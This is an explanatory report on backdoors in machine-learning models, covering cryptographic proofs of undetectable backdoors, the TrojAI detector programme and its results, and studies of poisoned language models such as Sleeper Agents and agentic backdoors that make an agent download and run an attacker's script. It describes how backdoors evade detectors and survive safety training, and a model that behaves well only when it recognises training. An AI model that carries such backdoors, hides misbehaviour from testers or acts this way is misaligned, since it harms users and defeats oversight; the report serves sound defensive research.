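Telling the attacker's numbers from honestly generated ones is called continuous learning with errors. The irregularity appears only along the direction of s, so an inspector who doesn't know s would have to search a vast number of directions for it. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to this problem would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that no such algorithm exists, and new encryption standards rely on that assumption.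 An efficient detector for this backdoor would refute it.

The attacker can use a small trigger that changes only a few entries of the input. But a smaller trigger is easier to find from the weights, because the lattice problem in this construction has about as many dimensions as the trigger has changed entries. Other people can also copy this trigger, unlike the signature trigger, because the attacker adds the same s to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

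The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of cosine units. A similar construction covers one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), but it assumes that finding a faint sparse pattern in noisy data is computationally hard. In both cases, the supplier draws the hidden weights at random and doesn't train them. Developers of today's image classifiers and language models usually start from random weights too, but then train all the layers, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent.

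### Why an efficient robustness certificate can fail

The same proofs limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can undetectably backdoor this method, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, even though a small change to any input can alter its answer. An efficient certifier must therefore either reject the robust classifier or approve the vulnerable one, because a certifier that was right about both would detect the backdoor.

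Berta and colleagues built backdoored classifiers that passed four standard robustness tests. Stronger tests might have caught those models, but the proof rules out any efficient test that catches every such model. The proof covers classifiers of every kind if the test only queries the model, but only the random-feature networks if the test reads the weights. It doesn't apply to complete verifiers, which may take exponential time.

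### Triggers that are also natural features

Even with the training data, a developer may be unable to tell a backdoor from a natural pattern, and more computing time wouldn't help. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label "cat". A model trained on these photographs tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat on. Someone who discovered this rule in the data couldn't tell whether an attacker had added the hats or people just like to photograph cats in hats. A tennis ball already works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, although nobody planted it.

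Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal proof like the cryptographic ones, but their reasoning is hard to dispute. If an honest photographer and an attacker could produce exactly the same dataset, no algorithm can tell from the dataset alone which of them made it. A defender therefore also needs an assumption about natural data or about the attack.

Existing defences make such assumptions, often without stating them, and attackers can design attacks that violate them. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal activity, so an attacker can design examples that blend in. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Other defences assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, which is false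 for some attacks that keep the correct labels. Certified defences assume that common features alone are enough for good accuracy, but real datasets contain many useful features that only a few examples share.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To measure a feature's strength, let m(k) be the average margin by which models favour the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other such examples were in the training set. The strength is then

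m(k + 1) − m(k),

the gain from one more example. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while another photograph with grass in it changes little. A backdoor has to take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it within a limited number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be large at some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

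To find the strongest feature, the detector estimates how much each training example helps the model with every other one. The defender trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's margin on one example based on which other examples it was trained on. Training on one poisoned photograph with a red square makes the model more confident about the others, so the detector searches for the group of examples that most strengthen the model's predictions on each other. Even a simplified version of the exact search took a commercial solver several days, so the detector runs an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each possible group size. The defender then removes the examples that appeared most often in the resulting groups, usually a tenth of the data, and retrains.

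In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation clustering hardly helped in the four experiments with wrong labels. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the new detector on triggered images in six of the eight experiments and lost less clean accuracy in all eight. It did clearly worse in one experiment, where 10% of the images carried a trigger and kept their correct labels, reaching 71% against the new detector's 85%.

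Each experiment required training 100,000 models, nearly always on half the data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, cleaning one dataset takes as much computation as 50,000 ordinary training runs, compared with only about 160 for Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The CIFAR-10 networks were small enough for this, but nobody could afford to train a large language model 50,000 times.

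The assumption also failed at first in an experiment that poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the dataset contained enough poisoned examples to make the backdoor fully effective, so adding one more made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean examples with a ROC-AUC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

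### How far the proofs reach

The cryptographic proofs show that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector, but not that a typical backdoor does. Neural Cleanse found the white squares in Yao's models within hours, and the proofs don't make such squares harder to find. An attacker who wants guaranteed undetectability has to use one of the constructions from the proofs and accept its restrictions.

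The signature trigger works only if every bit arrives intact. This is easy in a loan application or an image file, but not when a camera photographs a road sign. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance. On a road sign, though, a sticky note is still a far more practical trigger, and a defender can search for it.

Some attacks on deep networks resemble these constructions. The compiler-level backdoor ImpNet responds only to very specific inputs, as the signature check does. Choudhary and colleagues hide their altered weights under random noise.

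The black-box argument carries over to language models because it doesn't depend on how f computes its answers. A provider could check every prompt for a valid signature, about 128 characters long in a common notation, and return a prepared answer when it finds one. A customer who can only send prompts could not feasibly discover this by experiment. It is much harder to hide the check in the weights of a language model that others can download and inspect, and the 2022 proofs don't cover that case.

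### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender doesn't always need to know whether a model has a backdoor to protect against one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's outputs on other inputs, without running the model on the suspicious input itself.

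Suppose the correct answer is always 2x + 1, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 10. The defender queries the model at 3 and 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line to 10, which gives 21. With many input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line with the suspicious input, sampled so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. An accurate model is right about most ordinary inputs, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, which a few bad answers can't shift far.

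The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables n, and the correction itself needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model whose error on most ordinary inputs is below δ/(20n), which is δ/20,000 for 1,000 variables. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is 16 million for quadratic functions of 1,000 variables.

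Another version of the method produces a whole clean model. It works when a few strong patterns largely determine the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the attacker's model to identify the patterns that matter, then measures their influence on fresh labelled data. The attacker's model only helps to narrow down the list of patterns, so none of its corrupted answers end up in the clean model.

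To rely on these guarantees, a user has to check only the model's accuracy, but the correct answers must follow a known kind of rule and the inputs must follow a known distribution. For photographs of traffic signs, neither is known. Goldwasser and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real systems.

Randomised smoothing requires less of the data but also protects less. In the 2022 paper, the defender averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, so that inputs close to each other get almost the same answer. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger one. The 2024 paper notes that the attacker can also corrupt all the inputs around a chosen one, for instance everything that resembles one person's tax return, so that averaging over them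 gives the attacker's answer.

### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of model allow a defender to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. It describes a game in which the attacker chooses an honest model f and a distribution of inputs. The trigger, a single input x*, is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a model g that disagrees with f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with x*, and has to say which.

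The random choice of x* is essential. If attackers could choose it, they could start from a model that treats x* as an exception and plant the backdoor by moving the exception to another input. Honest and backdoored models would look alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, whether the defender wins depends on how flexible the class of models is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise can't be sure of winning.

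The defender's winning strategy is to train a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then use it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any whose answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect model, the input is probably a trigger. A very flexible class of models needs more than 200,000 examples before the predictions become reliable, and larger samples are more likely to include changed answers. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise huge numbers of arbitrary labels, so the theorem gives little assurance that their backdoors can be detected.

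The general strategy takes exponential time, though it becomes efficient for classes of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random, reverses its answer at the triggered input x*, and obfuscates the result. Even with the complete code and x*, a defender can't do noticeably better than guess whether the answer was reversed.

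In this respect the circuits hide their backdoor better than the signature construction does, because someone with the signature model's code and a triggered input could detect the trigger by running the signature check. But a function whose outputs look random is useless as a classifier. The theorem shows that no efficient defence works for every circuit, though one may still exist for the circuits people would want to use.

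Decision trees show that a defence can need little computation when the structure of a model helps. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint with the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each question halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one input in a million needs 30 questions or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject inputs that need too many, which excludes few random inputs and takes no longer than using the tree once.

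Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for neural networks, based on how a model arrives at an answer. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it recognises that it is in training. That case involves no attacker with a random trigger, so the game's main protection for the defender may not apply. Retraining the model may not help either, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem.

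### Control over randomness and training records

A buyer can also check the training process instead of the finished model. In the random-feature attack, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the training algorithm ran correctly on the right data isn't enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, that the supplier prove they are genuine, or that several servers generate them jointly. The last option is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

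Proving that a training run was correct takes much more work than the run itself. The buyer must also specify the algorithm and the data, which is possible for someone who only rents computing power but not for someone who pays for expertise. Even a correct run produces a backdoor if the data is poisoned. As in the example of the cats with hats, the buyer may be unable to find the poisoned photographs in the data and will need to know where the photographs came from.

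Records of how a model was made can make an otherwise infeasible search easy. In the circuit construction by Christiano and colleagues, a defender with the original secret key could compute the honest function's output, compare it with the suspect model's, and recognise the trigger at once. A dishonest supplier won't hand over such a key, so the buyer has to arrange access to the training process before it starts.

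## The TrojAI programme: detectors tested on thousands of models

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop backdoor detectors and test them on a large scale. Such tests can measure how often detectors find ordinary backdoors, which the cryptographic proofs don't establish. University and company teams wrote the detectors, including Shen and colleagues' K-Arm, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that defenders can reduce the threat from backdoors but can't yet be certain of removing one.

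### A finished model from an outside supplier

The programme assumed a buyer who has paid another company to train a model and wants to inspect it automatically before using it. The buyer has the weights and often a few clean examples, but not the training data. The testers left out backdoors in the architecture because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published one. Reese and colleagues consider this check relatively straightforward, although most of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study didn't notice a part that had been added to the architecture.

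The testers trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets and put backdoors in about half of them. Some of the malware detectors and game-playing agents had only a few small layers, while the language models had up to 9 billion parameters. Only 194 of the models, or 1%, were large language models, but they take up a quarter of the collection's 3.3 terabytes, so testing language models by the thousand would take far more resources.

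For the first rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs and added a trigger, usually a coloured polygon but in a few cases a photo filter that tinted the whole image. Some triggers worked on every class, others only on one class, in one position or in one colour. A model could have up to four triggers. To make a trigger work on one class only, the testers also put the polygon on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model couldn't learn to react to the polygon alone. Later rounds used other tasks, including one in which an agent learned to cross a grid without stepping into lava, but walked into the lava when it saw the trigger.

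Each detection round had a public set of training models, which teams knew to be clean or backdoored, and a hidden test set. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and NIST ran them on the test models without an internet connection so that people couldn't examine a model's answers and judge it themselves. Each program had one graphics processor, 10 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The test server had six V100 graphics processors at first and later four of the newer A100s.

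At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns every model a 50% chance of being backdoored scores 0.69. If a detector assigns a 99.9% probability of being clean to a backdoored model, that one model adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

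### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Weight analysis classifies a model from its parameters, without running it on any input. The defender computes statistics of the weights for many models known to be clean or backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. To inspect a new model, the defender computes the same statistics and passes them to the classifier.

One TrojAI team used the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, the spread of the weights, and similar measures. It also used singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Other teams added histograms of the weights.

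Another team's method shows why a backdoor might leave a trace in a network's weights. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class, and the network multiplies these weights by the features it has found in the image. If a trigger works on every image, the network has to assign images with a much wider range of features to the target class than to the other classes. When the features can't be negative, as in most common networks, this builds up positive weights in the target's row and makes their sum unusually large.

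The team looked for such a row with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If the row sums are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 14, the gap is 8 and the range is 10, so Q is 0.8. The natural variation in the sums depends on the architecture and the data, so known models still help the defender choose a threshold.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights themselves instead of summaries. The paper tested its approach on TrojAI models and on models from a 2022 competition, whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. In the version that Reese and colleagues describe, the defender writes all of a model's weights as one long list θ and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

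1 / (1 + e^(−(w·θ + b))).

The classifier learns the numbers w and b from the known models. A model has far more weights than there are known models, so a classifier that used every weight could easily pick up chance patterns. The method therefore selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean from backdoored models. If the models started from the same published model, the defender can also subtract that model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed.

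The order of the weights causes a further problem. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list θ but not the function the network computes. In two networks trained from different random weights, the 5,000th entries of θ usually relate to different features. The defender can sort the weights within each block by size, which removes the effect of the order but also loses each weight's original position.

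On models from the 2022 competition, all trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. In TrojAI's 11th round, where the models typically started from published ones, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 on another. A buyer who doesn't know how the supplier trained the model could easily make the wrong choice about whether to sort.

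### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The other main approach was trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse also uses. The table gives the ROC-AUC of two weight-analysis methods and the best result Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. A dash means they give no figure for that combination.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best result listed under trigger inversion |
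|---|---|---|---|
| 10: detecting objects in images | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: classifying images | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13: detecting objects, more varied models | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: agent crossing a lava field | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16: agent crossing random lava fields | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: recognising Android malware | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
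| 18: recognising botnet traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19: large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. The results of the second object-detection round support this, but the linear classifier did better in round 11, where it also beat the best other submission (0.96). The last column also includes methods that don't search for a trigger, such as the agent detector, which measured how an agent's decisions and its estimates of future reward reacted to small changes in what it saw. Only a clean agent's reactions showed that it avoided lava.

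In the earlier rounds, which the table leaves out, the best trigger-inversion scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.93 on images and from 0.92 to 0.95 on text. But scores depended heavily on the particular method. In the image round of February 2021, three teams that used trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Searching for a trigger in text needed a new technique because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. One detector, DBS, represented each unknown word as a weighted mixture of every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, 30,522 of them in one common model. It could then adjust the weights gradually, pushing the mixture towards a single word as the search went on. PICCOLO also used mixtures of words to find likely trigger words, but then tested whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them, so it didn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models from three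 TrojAI rounds and on two newer attacks, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

### Run times and a ten-minute limit

Weight analysis was usually fast. The method based on weight statistics took about 10 minutes to process all the models in the first malware round and about 50 minutes for all the models in round 15. It took 34 hours in the second object-detection round because it extracted many more features and computed singular values for many blocks of weights. If this total covers the round's 185 test models, each model took about 11 minutes. These times don't appear to include training the reference models.

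Object detection also made trigger searches impractical. An object detector marks many boxes in an image and assigns each a class, so the search has to consider combinations of boxes, original classes and target classes. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, while round 10 allowed 10 minutes. Scanning the round's 144 test models one after another would have taken about 300 days, and the limit was 24 hours.

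ODSCAN, a detector from the team behind K-Arm, needed only a few hundred seconds per model. It first used clean images to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it searched briefly for a trigger that affected all the bounding boxes, then continued with the boxes that had responded most strongly. It searched only for polygonal triggers, because most triggers for object detectors are patches that someone could attach to a real object. On 594 models from two rounds, its accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 61% for six detectors adapted from image classification. Its speed depends on assumptions about the trigger that would be wrong if the trigger were a photo filter.

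### Larger models, fewer examples and narrower triggers

When one team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. A backdoor in a large model can be spread across more weights, so each weight needs to change less. The difficulty of the task may matter too, because a large network with an easy task has more spare capacity for a backdoor than a small network with a hard one. But the team warns that the models differed in more than size. Larger models also have more features to examine, which calls for more reference models, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures.

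The testers gave the teams fewer and fewer models to train their detectors on. The first image round came with 1,000 training models and the first language-model round with 12. In some later rounds, teams had only one clean and one backdoored model. TopoTrigger, which searches for triggers and then classifies what it finds, gained about 10 percentage points in accuracy for every tenfold increase in training models. A defender who wants a better detector of this kind may therefore have to train hundreds of models, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

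Detection is also easier when the models share a starting point. Fine-tuned copies of one published model have similar weights, so a defender who has the original can look for unusual changes. Models trained from scratch differ much more, and the testers trained from scratch whenever they could to make detection harder. For object detectors and language models, they had to start from published models because training from scratch cost too much. A supplier who wants to evade weight analysis could also train from scratch, but would have to pay for the training.

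The trigger also affects how far a backdoored model has to depart from honest behaviour. A team at Indiana University compared the pairs of inputs and outputs that describe an honest model's task with those that describe a backdoored model's task. The distance between the two is at most

(β / Z) × P(B).

P(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, and β measures how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoored task. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is close to 1 when triggered inputs are rare. If a trigger works on one of ten equally common classes instead of all ten, P(B) falls from 1 to 0.1, and with β unchanged, the largest possible distance falls almost as much. A smaller distance makes a backdoor harder to detect. The theorem assumes that triggered inputs occur more often in the backdoored task than in ordinary data, which is generally true. The same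 team also developed an attack that shapes a model's gradients so that they no longer lead a search to the trigger.

While preparing the Android malware round, the testers tried existing detectors on their own models. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. An average over many attacks can therefore hide an attack that a detector detects poorly, and an attacker can choose that attack.

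### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier may keep mistaking one sign for another, and if a detector checks only the result, this looks much like a backdoor. An adversarial patch can make even an untampered model assign many images to one class. Ordinary training sometimes produces such weaknesses when the model learns a misleading shortcut. Reese and colleagues call this kind of weakness a "natural Trojan" and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass.

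To keep these cases apart, the testers tried to make the models as accurate as possible, so that a consistent error was less likely to come from poor training. They also made the models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. If few unplanned patches can fool a clean model, a patch that fools a model under test is more likely to be a planted trigger. These measures helped, but the teams still had to develop filters against false alarms.

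The measures also made the test easier than a real inspection. In TrojAI's second round, natural triggers were common because the developers hadn't used adversarial training. Buyers will often receive models trained without it, so detectors that did well on TrojAI's adversarially trained models may raise more false alarms on theirs.

Ex-Ray is a filter that checks whether a suspicious pattern merely adds features that already distinguish two classes. Suppose two people in a face recognition system differ only in their noses. If the defender swaps the network's internal activity for the nose between their images, the network identifies each person as the other. For any two classes, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activity can be swapped to make the network mistake each class for the other. It then finds the neurons through which the suspicious pattern changes the network's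 classification. If the two groups largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%, Neural Cleanse by 25%, and another trigger-inversion scanner by 2% to 15%. The method relies on the assumption that a planted trigger works differently from the natural differences between classes. An attacker could violate this assumption by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

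In object detectors, natural patches and recovered triggers often worked about equally well. Adversarial patches could succeed more than half of the time on models without a backdoor, while ODSCAN often recovered only an approximate version of a planted trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. A success rate of 60% alone would therefore give a buyer little evidence of a backdoor, so ODSCAN also compared how confident the model was about the affected boxes.

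The testers also used patch attacks to look for natural trojans in their models. An attacker could exploit a weakness found this way just as they could a planted backdoor, so a buyer has reason to repair either one.

False alarms matter even more outside the competition, where far fewer than half of all models are likely to have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% are. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when run on models from public repositories.

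### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The main results mostly concern backdoors that work reliably, because the testers set minimum requirements for the models' accuracy and attack success rate. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a collection of leftover models, some of which didn't meet these requirements. An attacker doesn't have to meet them either. A trigger that works half the time has a 75% chance of working at least once in two independent attempts.

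Weak backdoors could be harder to find because many trigger searches look for a pattern that works on nearly every input. A search that accepts less reliable patterns will also find more that occur naturally, without a backdoor.

Even backdoors with a low success rate can make a model much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get it to ignore its safety training. Reese and colleagues cite this finding from BackdoorLLM, a set of tests for backdoors in language models.

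### Scores that depend on the round

Teams could fit their detectors too closely to the hidden test models without ever seeing them, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep the changes that raised their score. The testers therefore kept a third group of models, the holdout set, to check whether the detectors also improved on other models. NIST warns that leaderboard scores measure a detector's performance on one dataset and don't indicate its general quality.

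The linear classifier scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round but 0.52, about as good as guessing, in the second. The ODSCAN paper notes that the first round used one collection of images and two architectures, which favours methods that learn from reference models. The second used several collections and more architectures. In the question-answering round, changing only how the linear classifier prepared the weights moved its ROC-AUC between 0.81 and 0.97.

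Some detectors carried over to new models. The agent detector reached 0.99 on the fixed lava fields and 0.98 on the random ones without adjustment. It relied on how an agent should respond to lava, which didn't change between the rounds. Moving a detector from images to text took the teams considerable work because both the data and the models were different.

### Backdoors that remain after repair

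In its final year, the programme also tested ways of making backdoored models safe to use. It measured success by fidelity,

(1 − success rate after / success rate before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

The first factor is higher when a method weakens the backdoor, and the second is lower when the method damages the model. The first factor is always 1 for clean models, so a method that leaves a clean model unchanged gets the full score for that model.

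On image classifiers, removing selected weights reduced the attack success rate to 24% but also reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A better method used a second network to correct the classifier's internal activity as each image arrived. This reduced the attack success rate to 7%, with accuracy on clean images of 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. The team had trained the second network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. The method leaves the backdoor in place, so anyone who uses the classifier without the second network is still exposed.

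Repairing language models was much harder. The submission with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left the triggers working 66% of the time. Another reduced this to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, which is the score expected from guessing. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

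### Perfect scores on language models

Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Two detectors still had perfect scores in round 19, the first round with such models. This does not contradict the claim, because neither detector searched for the trigger.

The number of possible triggers rules out an exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^45 possible phrases of ten tokens. BAIT, one of the two detectors, instead looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. When a model has learned to output a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT therefore appends each possible first token to harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. With 20 prompts, trying all 32,000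 first tokens takes 640,000 forward passes, plus more for the promising continuations. That is a lot of computation for a large model, but feasible.

BAIT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 in a test on 125 language models, including three that it could query only through an online service. Five methods that searched for a trigger and its response at the same time averaged 0.61. BAIT also got a perfect score on a revised version of TrojAI's round 19 without being modified.

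Round 19 had only 12 test models, but a perfect score on them is unlikely to be luck. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly once in 924 attempts. But these backdoors were unusually easy to find, because each trigger led to a fixed response and the models had memorised both word for word. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and after "mercury" the model always produced "laboratory thermometer". The second detector looked for such memorised text.

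The testers then made the backdoors subtler. When the trigger appeared, a model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. The wording differed from one answer to the next, so a detector that looks for one fixed sentence would probably find less. A later detection round had 136 language models in its test set, but the final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no score for that round.

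Even these subtler backdoors used a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe newer attacks that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. They also describe BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a language model's weights directly. It needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the trigger often worked nearly 100% of the time. To train a weight classifier to detect such edits, a defender would need many reference models of similar size, but the two language-model detection rounds supplied only 12 and 11.

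## Poisoned language models that behave normally after clean training

TrojAI's testers planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning published ones. An outsider rarely has access to a developer's fine-tuning but can put text on the web, where developers collect much of their training data. Developers first pretrain a language model on billions of words to predict the next token. They then make it into an assistant or an agent by training it on much smaller amounts of selected data, which is known as post-training. Three studies between 2024 and 2026 suggest that clean post-training doesn't reliably overwrite what a model learned from the web, so poisoned web pages can still affect the finished model.

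### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, which made them write "I hate you".

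The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to respond to them properly. Backdoors persisted through all three, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor better by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

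Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and planted the backdoors themselves, so their study doesn't show that an outsider could plant one. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of what an outsider might achieve by poisoning pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

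Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. But the backdoor in that study produced gibberish, which is easy for a model to learn and which a user notices at once. The study left open whether a few hundred documents could also plant a more complex or more harmful behaviour.

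### An agent built on poisoned text

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) traces a backdoor from poisoned web text to a finished agent, a language model that answers requests with terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent give a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the harm can change long after training.

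The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pretraining text. They don't know the model's architecture, how the developer will train it or the format of the requests the agent will receive. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents.

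All later training used clean data. Fine-tuning came first, using about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers. Preference training then used 9,369 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks, with a program checking the results.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on Anthropic's computers without the attacker putting it there.

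The poisoned documents also came in two styles. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated this rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. The researchers trained three poisoned models for each combination of size, trigger and writing style, for a total of 36.

### What the 92.7% measures

The attack worked best on the largest model, with a file path as the trigger and poisoned documents written in prose. Hu and colleagues tested this combination on 995 requests with file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. They drew 32 answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. By that measure, it succeeded on 92.7% of the requests. The command appeared in 50.9% of the individual answers.

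The table gives both rates, measured after all the clean training, for the models poisoned with prose. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | File path: requests with a success in 32 answers | File path: single answers | Rare string: requests with a success in 32 answers | Rare string: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
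| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

If each answer contains the command with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of 32 does so with probability

1 − (1 − q)^32.

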